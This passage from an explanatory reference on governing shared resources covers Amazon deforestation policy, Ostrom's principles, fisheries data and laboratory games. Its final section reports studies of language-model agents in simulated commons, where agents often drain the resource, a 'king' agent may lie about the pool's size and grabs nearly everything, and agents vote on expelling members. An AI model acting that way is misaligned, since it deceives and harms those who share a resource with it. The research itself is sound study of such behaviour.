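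During the court case, a farming group submitted a study that concluded the moratorium had never reduced deforestation. Specialists told Repórter Brasil that its methods were flawed. A study published in Science in July 2026 found that the moratorium had reduced clearing in areas at risk by 35% in its first decade. It predicted that ending the moratorium could add up to 1.4 million hectares of clearing over the next ten years, or up to 1,400 km² a year, which is 42% of the 2026 total. The 13 million hectares in the title of the brief by Rajão and colleagues is an estimate of the forest at risk, not a forecast of clearing.

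The record low of 2026 does not show that the moratorium was unnecessary. The traders left it almost halfway through the year that INPE measured, and farmers often wait several years after clearing land before they plant soy. Any effect of their leaving may not show up in the figures until the late 2020s.

### Prices and drought

The most serious rival explanation for the slowdown after 2004 is that farming became less profitable. Soy and beef prices fell in the mid-2000s, just as the government was tightening enforcement. In *Deforestation slowdown in the Brazilian Amazon: prices or policies?* (2015), Assunção, Gandour and Rocha confirmed that clearing responds to prices. After allowing for this, they estimated that policies that began in 2004 and 2008 prevented about 73,000 km² of clearing between 2005 and 2009, or 56% of the clearing that would otherwise have occurred. Prices also began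 to recover in 2007, but clearing rose only slightly in 2008 and fell by 42% the next year.

Low farm output doesn't explain the latest decline either. Márcio Astrini, who directs a network of Brazilian environmental groups, said in an Associated Press story that agriculture had been setting production and export records while deforestation fell. Farmers can produce more by using old pasture better, though some landholders may still have taken a loss.

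Drought also helps fires spread into standing trees, and the Prodes figure excludes most of this damage. After the severe drought of 2023–24, Imazon mapped about 34,700 km² of newly degraded forest between August 2024 and June 2025. In the same months a year later it mapped about 2,500 km², a drop of 93%, while its measure of outright clearing fell by only 28%. By INPE's figures, clearing fell both during and after the drought, so wetter weather can't be the main cause of that decline.

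Low clearing rates therefore don't mean the forest is healthy. ABC News reports that fire, logging and drought have degraded about 40% of the Amazon, and that a strong El Niño could bring more hot, dry weather in 2026 and 2027.

### Institutions that a new government can undo

The rules against illegal clearing and the satellites remained largely in place under Bolsonaro, but officials stopped making full use of them. The damage therefore began quickly, but Lula's government could also stop it fairly quickly by restarting the existing system. In the meantime, Brazil lost about 17,000 km² more forest than in the previous four years, nearly as much as Heilmayr and colleagues estimate the moratorium saved in a decade.

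The moratorium survived Bolsonaro's presidency but ended under Lula, when state governments made it expensive to take part in. It failed for different reasons from federal enforcement, which is an argument for having both, since some protection can then remain if either the government loses interest or traders leave the agreement.

The moratorium also had a weakness that Ostrom's principles would have predicted. Traders and environmental groups wrote the rules, but farmers bore much of the cost and had little say. Many turned to their state legislatures, where they had more influence. Compensating farmers who gave up legal clearing might have weakened their opposition, but someone would have had to fund it.

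Federal enforcement still depends heavily on elections. ABC News' *Environmentalists celebrate Lula's reelection in Brazil* (2026) reports that Lula won 51.78% to 48.21% on 25 October 2026 against Bolsonaro's son Flávio, who had promised policies like his father's. A coalition of environmental groups estimates that seven in ten members of the incoming Congress oppose its agenda, so the next threat to the system may be a change in the law.

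## What large samples and laboratory experiments show

Northern cod, Rapa Nui and the Amazon became standard examples because the losses there were large, or seemed to be, and Tikopia and Maine's lobster fishery because their people seemed to have avoided such losses. Cases chosen for their outcomes can't show how often people who share a resource ruin it. Better evidence comes from large samples and from experiments in which researchers set the rules.

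### Why famous cases mislead

Books about collapses don't show how common collapse is, because few people write books about a pasture that stayed much the same for 300 years. Studies of long-lasting institutions have the opposite fault, since they leave out the institutions that failed. Suppose 1,000 villages each have a shared forest, 800 of them employ a guard, and half the forests survive with or without one. A researcher who visits only the 500 surviving forests finds guards at 400 of them and may conclude that guards saved the trees. To see the mistake, the researcher would also have to visit the 500 ruined forests, where 400 had guards too.

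Agrawal warned that many conclusions from research on common property might hold only for the cases studied. Studying more cases would help, but it would not be enough to test all of the roughly 35 factors he counted, because even 30 yes-or-no factors could combine in more than a billion ways.

### Ostrom's principles in 77 cases

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) is the best-known attempt to test Ostrom's design principles on a larger sample that includes both successes and failures. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás collected 91 studies and rated each from 1 to 5 by how far it supported the principles. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". Nine theoretical works averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

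They then took 77 individual cases from the more detailed studies. For each one they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles its institutions met. They split three of the eight principles in two, which gave 11 features. These are the numbers of successes among cases with and without each feature:

| Feature | Successes with it | Successes without it |
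|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Somebody keeps watch | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Those who keep watch are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
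| Penalties start small and grow | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government accepts the group's right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups sit inside bigger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common with each feature than without it, and the link was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for all but the last. The difference was especially large for having monitors who answer to the users. For example, at Jylachitti, a forest in the hills of Nepal, households paid and supervised two guards. At Dhulikhel, another forest in the hills, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no say over their work, and people were starting to take too much timber by the end of the study.

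Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have a second person check the coding of every case, and that where they disagreed with a study's author, they recorded the author's view. Their data might therefore overrate both the rules and the results of villages that an author admired. Most studies also left out some principles, so only 22 of the 77 cases could be used to test whether costs matched benefits, and no feature could be tested with more than 63. The comparison excluded cases with mixed or unclear outcomes, which probably makes success and failure look more distinct than they are.

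The features also tend to occur together. A village that pays its own guards probably also holds meetings and settles disputes, so testing one feature at a time can't show which of them helped. Cause and effect may also be reversed. In a study of 95 community forests in India, Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. A healthy forest could also make guards more likely, by earning the money to pay them.

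Cox and colleagues concluded that Ostrom's principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it. They agreed with critics that the principles leave out important outside pressures, such as nearby markets. They also couldn't say whether the principles apply to resources much larger than a community can manage. Their results are good evidence that successful and failed institutions differ in roughly the ways Ostrom described. But the 77 cases weren't a random sample, so the share that succeeded isn't a reliable estimate of how often communities succeed.

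### Do catch shares prevent collapse?

Economists often recommend catch shares for ocean fisheries. A government sets a total catch for the year and gives each fisher or company a fixed percentage of it, which in many systems they can sell. When the whole fleet shares a single quota instead, boats race to catch fish before the fleet reaches the limit. An owner with a 2% share has no need to race, and gets 2% of any increase in the total catch if the stock grows.

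Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared more than 11,000 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. By 2003, those with catch shares were half as likely to have collapsed as the others, according to Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He’ll Fish Forever*. Fisheries that had used catch shares longer were in better shape. Only about 1% of the fisheries used them, according to KUCB's *Catch shares might save fisheries* (2008).

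Governments did not assign catch shares to fisheries at random. To divide a quota and hold each owner to a share, a country needs stock surveys, accurate landing records and inspectors. A fishery with all three would probably do better than most under other rules too.

To allow for this, the economists repeated the analysis using only the ecosystems and kinds of fish in which catch shares existed, matched fisheries that had catch shares with similar ones that didn't, and compared fisheries with their own past. The benefit remained. Comparing a fishery with its own past accounts for lasting advantages, such as a rich and competent government, but not for other reforms introduced at the same time. Costello and Gaines explain in *Can Catch Shares Save Fisheries* that the system combines a limit on the total catch with trade in shares of it. If a government introduces a strict limit along with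 the shares, researchers may credit the shares with the limit's effect.

The study's measure of collapse is also a problem, because it counted a fishery as collapsed once its catch, rather than its stock, fell below 10% of its past peak. A fishery can therefore count as collapsed because a government closed it to let the stock recover, but not while a fleet is still taking large catches from a shrinking stock. Costello told Pacific Standard that catch shares "actually prevent collapse". The study makes that plausible, but it's better evidence for combining limits, monitoring and secure shares than for trade in shares alone.

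### The state of the world's fish stocks

The broadest figures come from the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency. Its 2026 report classified 37.6% of marine fish stocks as overfished and the other 62.4% as sustainably fished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). In the mid-1970s the overfished share was about 10%. FAO's June 2025 review had put the sustainable share at 64.5%, as World Fishing reported. The 2026 report used a new method and covered more stocks, according to MSC (2026), an organisation that certifies fisheries, so some of the two-point drop may come from the way FAO counted.

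FAO generally calls a stock overfished when it has fallen below about 80% of the size that would give the maximum sustainable yield, which can be well short of collapse. In the hypothetical bay from the start of this reference, that yield comes at a stock of 50, so the threshold is 40. If four rivals kept the stock at 36, it would count as overfished, although they could go on landing 9.2 units every year. If two rivals kept it at 46.7, it would count as sustainably fished, although together they would earn less than a sole owner. FAO's figure is therefore higher than the number of collapsed stocks and lower than the number of fisheries that are overused in the economic sense.

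Sustainable stocks supplied 72.6% of the assessed catch by volume in 2023, though they made up a smaller share of the number of stocks. FAO attributes the difference to better management of the large, productive stocks. Its fisheries director, Manuel Barange, told Mongabay that insufficient management was a bigger problem than illegal fishing.

The share of stocks fished sustainably varies widely by region. According to the journalist Sharon Atieno, the 2025 review found that more than 85% were sustainably fished off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, around Australia and New Zealand, and in the Antarctic. More than half were overfished off north-west Africa, as were 65% in the Mediterranean and Black Seas. Antarctic stocks did well even though most of those waters are high seas, where Hannesson expected cooperation to be hardest. An international commission sets catch limits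 there.

*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) covers stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached managers' target levels. In regions with less developed management, fleets took about three times as large a share of the fish, and stocks were about half as abundant. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for catch shares, because countries that can afford to assess their fish also tend to have other advantages.

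Some of the good news may also come from optimistic assessments. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024), Graham Edgar and colleagues compared past estimates for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years. For overfished stocks, the earlier figures were generally too high, and many apparent recoveries shrank or disappeared once more data came in. After correcting for this bias, they calculated that the number of stocks below a tenth of their historical peak was probably 85% higher than recognised.

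Such revisions can be large. The estimate of northern cod's spawning stock in 2022, for example, fell by almost two-fifths between two assessments. Edgar and colleagues' result weakens the claim that well-managed stocks have recovered, particularly the most depleted ones, and it means that managers may ease their limits too soon. It doesn't show that management is useless, and it is much weaker evidence on whether unassessed stocks are in worse condition, which is the more important comparison for judging institutions.

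### Games with and without talking

Laboratory experiments let researchers give good institutions to some groups at random, which they can't do when comparing real fisheries. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested how people share a resource when they can make agreements ("covenants"), punish each other (the "sword"), or do both.

Eight players each received tokens every round and divided them between two investments. The safe investment paid 5 cents per token. The shared investment paid the group 23X − 0.25X² cents, where X was the total number of tokens invested in it, and the players split this money in proportion to the tokens each had put in. Each extra token lowered the return on everyone else's, as an extra boat does in Gordon's fishery.

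The group's surplus, after subtracting the 5 cents each token could have earned elsewhere, is 18X − 0.25X². It peaks at 324 cents, when the group invests 36 tokens. Players who each think only of their own earnings will invest 8 tokens apiece, or 64 in total, which cuts the surplus to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum. At 72 tokens the surplus is zero, as under open access.

Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives the results as percentages of the maximum:

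| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 10 | 37% |
| No communication | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | nearly 100% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 25 | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the gain |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Choose their own fines (four groups that did) | 25 | 93% |
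| Choose their own fines (two groups that declined) | 25 | 56% |

When players could not communicate, those with 10 tokens to invest did about as badly as the theory of self-interest predicts. Those with 25 did much worse, although the theory predicts that each player in either group will put 8 tokens into the shared investment. Because they had more to invest, they could do more damage by misjudging the others, and they ended up slightly worse off than if nobody had put anything into it. They tended to invest more until returns fell sharply, then cut back and start again. Peter Deadman found the same cycle in 1997 when he programmed simple artificial agents with similar rules of thumb.

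Players who talked mostly kept their word, although in theory talking should have made no difference, because their promises weren't binding and their choices stayed anonymous. With 10 tokens, they broke an agreement on only 19 of 368 occasions. With 25, they did so 13% of the time. When the total invested was too high, the others complained to the whole group, sometimes in terms such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and that was often enough to make the culprit comply again.

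Talking worked much better than fines, which worked badly without discussion. Players paid 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from someone else. They usually fined people who had invested heavily, but some players who had been fined took revenge on low investors, whom they suspected of fining them. A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, likewise found that fines did not increase cooperation, whether or not players could talk.

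Ostrom's figures leave it unclear how much fines add to the benefit of talking. Groups that talked once and could then fine each other kept 69% of the maximum after costs, not much more than the 62% kept by groups that talked before every round and had no fines. The 93% came from four groups that had chosen to set up a system of fines and may have been more cooperative to begin with. Comparing them with the two groups that declined therefore has the same problem as comparing fisheries with and without catch shares.

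The games also made agreement easier than it often is outside a laboratory. All eight players had the same tokens and returns, so an equal split was fair and efficient. *Covenants before the swords* describes an experiment in which some players gained more from cooperation than others. Most groups still reached agreements, and the threat of punishment discouraged cheating. But the agreements tended to favour equality, and earnings stayed well below the maximum. This result fits Hannesson's calculations for unequal fleets.

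Most of Ostrom's players were students with little at stake, but people who depend on shared resources have behaved in similar ways. Juan Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues (2000) ran a wood-gathering game with villagers in Colombia. Players in five villages could talk between rounds, while those in five others faced a limit on time spent in the forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding it. The villagers under the limit took more than those who could talk. In north-eastern Brazil, Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2008) found that fishers who contributed more in a similar game used nets with larger holes on their own lake, which let young fish escape.

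In the standard game, the shared investment resets at the start of each round, no matter how much players overused it in the previous one. The results are therefore evidence about overuse, but they can't show whether the same people would have let a fish stock collapse.

### How far "reliably" holds

The claim that competition reliably destroys shared resources comes closest to the truth in the baseline game, where strangers can't talk, punish each other or change the rules. Those players consistently overused the resource, about as much as predicted when stakes were small and more than predicted when stakes were large. But a few minutes of conversation greatly improved the result. Ostrom concluded that overuse is "not a determinant and inescapable outcome" when many people share a resource.

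The field evidence also contradicts the word "reliably" if it is meant to apply to any shared resource. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) describes histories that range from tragedy to success, with many in between. More than a third of fish stocks are overfished, which is too many to treat Hardin's tragedy as a rare accident. But most stocks are not overfished, even though nearly all of them have more than one user.

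It is harder to test whether competition reliably causes overuse where there are no effective rules. Stocks are in worse condition where management is weak, but even off north-west Africa a large minority are not overfished. Some of these may be protected by informal rules that outsiders haven't noticed, and others may cost too much to catch. If boats in the hypothetical bay stopped making money when the stock fell to 45 instead of 20, FAO would count the stock as sustainably fished even under open access.

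## Language-model agents that share a simulated resource

In simulations with AI agents, overuse in one round usually leaves less of the resource for the next, unlike in the standard laboratory game. Each user of the resource is played by a language model, an AI system trained to read and write text. Every round, a program gives the model the amount left, prompts it for an amount to take and updates the stock. Researchers can simulate the same lake hundreds of times and change one rule, an experiment that was impossible with Newfoundland's cod.

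### GovSim's lake

Most of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

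If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the 50 that remain grow back to 100, and each agent can land 120 tons in a year. An agent that takes everything the others leave gets 60 tons once and then nothing. So an agent that trusts the others to hold back, and looks more than six months ahead, has no reason to empty the lake. But even slight overfishing can empty it quickly. If each agent tries to take 12 tons a month instead of 10, the lake is empty in the third month.

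Most models of the time failed to sustain the resource. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 tested, sustained it for all 12 months in 53% of runs, compared with 47% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4 Turbo. Many of the others used it up in the first month and harvested 20 tons per agent, a sixth of what they could have harvested with restraint.

Piatti and colleagues thought that the weaker models couldn't foresee what would happen if everyone took too much. When they asked models to choose a catch without a group, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. They then added a line to each agent's memory stating how large a catch would shrink the stock if everyone took it, and groups lasted four months longer on average. The line combined a moral idea (what if everybody did that?) with a number. The number probably accounted for much of the improvement, since Silverio, Chezan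 and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that explicit figures in a prompt helped more than abstract ethical appeals.

Talking also helped limit overuse, which rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for four of the better models. But agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a routine before a newcomer joined with instructions to pursue only its own profit. The survival rate dropped from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's catch fell by almost half. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

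Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and found that the same models succeeded and failed as in the original. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also reproduced most of the results and added newer models trained to reason through a problem before answering, including DeepSeek-R1. These models did better than general-purpose models of similar size, which fits the idea that poor foresight was much of the problem.

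### Draining an energy reserve

An agent that empties a lake may have misjudged the consequences, or it may have understood them and expected its rivals to take the fish first. The energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations because they also calculated what well-informed, selfish rivals would have done.

Four agents each manage an electricity user that generates some of its own power. Each user needs 10 kWh a night and has 7.25 kWh to spare from the day, so it is 2.75 kWh short, and the four together are 11 kWh short each round. An agent can draw on a shared reserve or switch off some of its user's demand, and the public grid supplies the rest at a higher cost. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. It regrows like the fish in the Gordon–Schaefer model, fastest when half full, and heavy use reduces its capacity.

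The agents could not communicate or see one another's choices. Each was instructed to keep its own service running until the run ended. The prompt included a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to conserve it. Each run used four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) and lasted 24 rounds, though the agents weren't told how long it would last.

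In the main experiment, the researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrew. The table shows the reserve's average shortfall below half full over the run, as a percentage of the half-full level. The last two columns are for the calculated rivals, each of which maximises its own service. Their discount factor is the weight they give to the next round relative to the present one.

| Peak regrowth (kWh a round) | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Calculated rivals, factor 0.95 | Calculated rivals, factor 0.90 |
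|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 13.2 | 24.1 | 35.5 | 0 | 35.6 |
| 9.17 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 0 | 58.2 |

The agents left the reserve in good condition as long as peak regrowth could cover the 11 kWh. When it couldn't, all three models ran the reserve down. In the scarcest condition, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

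To prevent this, the group had to save only 1.83 kWh a round, given peak regrowth of 9.17 kWh. That is about 0.46 kWh per agent, or less than 5% of a night's demand. Instead, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 21% more than the reserve could replace. As a result, they had to take power from the grid later, with at least 93% of it coming in the second half of the run.

If competition alone had caused this, the calculated rivals would have drained the reserve as well. At a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 5% a round, they conserved it in every condition. At 0.90, or about 11%, they drained it roughly as far as the language models did. The researchers also calculated what a single planner would do on behalf of all four users. These are the results for the scarcest condition:

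| Who decides | Factor 0.95 | Factor 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for the whole group | Conserves | Conserves |
| Four rivals, each for itself | Conserve | Drain |

So short-sightedness, at least at this level, drains the reserve only when the users are also rivals. Suppose that drawing one extra kWh now reduces the group's service by 10 kWh ten rounds later. A planner with a discount factor of 0.90 values that loss at 3.5 kWh today and leaves the energy alone. A rival with the same factor bears only a quarter of the loss, which it values at 0.87 kWh, so it takes the extra one. With a factor of 0.95, the rival values its share of the loss at 1.5 kWh, so it leaves the energy alone too.

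Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the four-rival calculation "open access", but no newcomers can join, so it is closer to the hypothetical bay with four owners than to a fishery anyone may enter.

The match with a factor of 0.90 doesn't show that the models discount the future at that rate. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve regrows or a failure to anticipate the other agents could produce the same pattern. The calculated rivals also choose fixed policies for an endless future, which is a simpler problem than the agents faced. Greater reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Gemini's average shortfall in the scarcest condition dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%, but GPT's and Grok's did not clearly change.

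### Bosses and kings

Some agents take so much that they make themselves poorer. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool that starts at $120 and doubles each round, but never exceeds $120. An ordinary agent may take up to $30 a round. It earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool.

In the equal version, all four choose at the same time. Borah then gave one agent more power, following an earlier experiment with people. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king can lie about the size of the pool before the others choose.

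Across eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than in the equal game, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run with a boss and in none with a king. GPT-4o was one of the few models that kept it going in every run with an honest king.

A king who emptied a full pool would earn $40, but only once. If all four agents took $15 each, every agent would earn $20 a round and have more than that king by the third round. Yet when GPT-4o-mini played the king, it took nearly everything in the first round. The four agents together earned an average of $42, compared with $1,032 in the equal game. The same model chose a sustainable share every time in a separate test, so it could calculate one but didn't apply that calculation as king.

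The figures for single models are rough because each model had only five runs in each version. Borah's peasants also can't talk, protest or punish. Tikopia's chiefs had a lot of formal power too, but a commoner could ask a maru to intercede.

### Voting on a rule and copying the successful

The energy users and Borah's agents could not make rules, but the agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) could. Each round they proposed a rule in plain language and voted for one. They also decided how hard to fish, had to eat a fixed amount and could pay to punish someone. They could see how their peers behaved and how well those peers were doing. Nobody gave them a formula linking their choices to their earnings, so they had to learn from results.

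To find out what helped groups survive, the researchers switched off voting, information about peers, or both. Runs could last up to 50 rounds. Groups with neither survived for 16.2 rounds on average, and groups with only information about peers for 17.6. Groups that could vote but not see their peers' results lasted 27.1 rounds. The reported averages imply about 23 rounds for groups with both.

Copying successful agents can be unwise in an overfished lake, because the richest agent may be the one that has just taken the most. The difference was greatest among agents that started with selfish beliefs, which lasted 38.2 rounds when they could only vote. These results come from three models. A run also ended as soon as any agent starved, and some altruistic groups failed because they fished too little.

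### Laws written as code

The agents in Gupta's simulation could ignore the rule they had chosen. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) removed that possibility. Five agents fish a version of GovSim's lake and discuss the results, and each may then propose a law written as a short program. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tests the proposal on a copy of the lake and shows the voters the outcome. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round. Enforcement is therefore perfect and costs the agents nothing, whereas Japanese villages had to post guards to enforce their rules.

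Each agent needs 7 fish a round, or 35 for the group. An agent that catches too few must use its savings, and if those run out it starves and leaves the game. Rehm used three lakes and eight models, with five runs per model, so each percentage below is the share of 40 runs that lasted all 12 rounds without an agent starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch at the end | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
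| Capacity stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Capacity falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Capacity falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant lake, laws saved nine more groups out of 40. Taken alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look impressive by luck. Correcting for this raises the figure to 21%, so the benefit is plausible but not established.

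In the second lake, the early abundance was just enough to make up for the later shortage if the agents saved and wasted no fish. Almost no group managed this, whether or not it had laws.

The third lake could not feed everyone by fishing alone. Its final sustainable catch of 28 could feed exactly four agents, so expelling one would have left enough fish for the rest. Under Rehm's measure, a group that expels a member still counts as a success if nobody starves.

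Agents often proposed expulsions but seldom approved them. In the third lake, they voted on 118 bills whose test run named the agents to be expelled. Of these, 91 would have expelled two or more agents at once, and only one of the 91 passed. Agents who would have been expelled supported such bills 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed only 18%. Rehm blames the vote for dooming these groups. But many of the bills would have expelled more agents than the final food supply required, so rejecting them wasn't always a mistake.

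### Why voters accept a delayed expulsion

A few expulsion bills did better. These would take effect only under some future condition, so the preview showed no one leaving. To check whether this explained their success, Rehm took one such law from a run and put slightly different versions to a vote, collecting 2,382 usable ballots. When the law expelled an agent at once and the preview named the victim, 8% of voters approved, compared with 55% when the expulsion was delayed.

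These two versions differ in both timing and whether the ballot names the victim. Two other versions help separate the effects. Immediately expelling an unnamed agent won 15% approval, while expelling a named agent after a delay won 33%. Both delay and anonymity therefore raised approval, but delay raised it more.

Most voters knew they were approving an expulsion, since two-thirds of the reasons they gave for their votes on the delayed version mentioned it. Showing them the full program lowered support for both versions but did not close the gap between them. When food was scarcest, voters approved the delayed expulsion about as often as a similar law that harmed nobody.

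The plan for Maine's lobsters also put off a sacrifice until conditions got worse, but the commission repealed it before it took effect. Laws in Rehm's lake take effect automatically, which makes a delayed sacrifice easier to carry out. It also means that a group can harm a member it would have refused to harm if that member had been named.

### What a treasury changed

Rehm also gave some groups in the third lake a treasury of 100 fish, which they could distribute only by passing a law. The share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs. Agents almost stopped proposing expulsions when they had food to hand out.

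But 29 of the 40 groups still failed. A group that managed the lake well would have been at most 7 fish short each round, or 84 over the whole game, so the 100 fish in the treasury would have fed everyone and the group would not have had to choose a victim. Most of the groups that failed must therefore have overfished, which a reserve doesn't prevent, or failed to share out the treasury in time.

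Turning on extended reasoning, without a treasury, also raised the success rate to 27.5%. All eleven successes involved expulsions, because agents proposed more of them and approved a larger share. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate to only 15%, which was not a statistically clear improvement. That agent could approve any expulsion, but it passed far fewer laws than the groups that reasoned at length.

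### From four users to hundreds

All of these groups are small, and Hannesson's calculations suggest that cooperation gets harder as rivals multiply. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested groups of up to 256. Running so many models every round would be expensive, so they had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They prompted for selfish behaviour in half of the strategies and for behaviour that would benefit the group in the other half.

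In their common-pool game, a restrained user takes half of an equal share of the stock, and an aggressive user takes a whole share. The stock grows back completely if everyone is restrained and is gone in one round if everyone is aggressive. Users see how many others showed restraint in the previous round, but not which ones. In a group of four, one aggressive user takes an extra eighth of the stock. In a group of 64, the extra is only a 128th, so taking it makes little difference to what that user can harvest later.

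The researchers then simulated a population of 512 people who each choose a model and an attitude for their assistant and tend to copy people whose assistants earn more. With groups of four, 56% of the population ended up choosing the cooperative attitude, and welfare was 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. With groups of 64, the figures were 19% and 15%.

Small groups protect cooperators partly through luck. If half the population is cooperative, a cooperator in a group of four will have three cooperative partners about one time in eight. Such groups earn a lot, and others copy them. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 others are cooperative is practically zero, so almost every cooperator shares the stock with members who take more and earn more.

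Cooperative strategies did not always produce high welfare in large groups. When all 64 strategies came from Gemini's cooperative set, welfare reached only about half of its possible range. The strategies were fixed programs that had two possible actions and could not communicate, so the study shows only how large groups fare without institutions.

### When one partner is different

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a different problem, in which players must pay to prevent a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. They keep the rest of their money if the fund reaches 120 units; otherwise they lose it all with a probability stated in advance. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

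Four of the five models paid about 20 at every level of risk above zero, although at low risk the group would have been better off paying nothing. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and the payment could achieve nothing. This behavior is closer to a habit of paying an equal share than to cooperation.

Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players, each paying exactly its share, never missed the target. When the researchers replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, which usually paid nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The other five still paid only their own shares, which left nothing to cover the shortfall.

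Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if players copied those who earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen did best, because the player who pays least always earns the most within a group. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. When the population had 30 members who met in changing groups of six, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk.

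This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' finding that larger groups favoured selfishness, because Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population while leaving six players in each game. Adding users to one resource makes restraint harder, but adding groups can make it easier because people can compare them and see that those with a freeloader often fail.

### Which models, and which rules

Most of the 2026 studies used small, inexpensive models, and none used the strongest models available by the end of the year. More capable models may plan better, but companies that deploy thousands of agents have a reason to use cheap ones, which is why Huynh and colleagues chose theirs.

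Survival rates from different games also can't show a trend, so high scores in a newer simulation aren't evidence of progress. The same model, GPT-4o, survived 53% of runs in GovSim and every run of Borah's equal game, but Borah's rules were gentler. An agent that takes $3 from Borah's pool earns only 25 cents more that round than if it had left the money there, whereas a GovSim agent earns nothing from fish it leaves in the lake until a later month.

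### Who sets the goal

In a simulation, the researcher sets the agents' goals. *Theory of Scene* (2026) prompts agents to maximise their long-run harvest in a version of GovSim without discussion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues asked each agent to keep its own service running. Huynh and colleagues initially gave their agents no personal goal. When they then told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment at zero risk dropped from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Both still paid about 20 units when the risk was 10%.

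A one-sentence note had an even larger effect in Rehm's experiments. When food was scarcest, agents approved their own expulsion 34% of the time. A note about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Asking whether such agents are selfish by nature therefore makes little sense. An agent working in an economy will usually get its goal from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and principals who compete with one another have a reason to ask for more than their share.

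### Short games and fast-growing stocks

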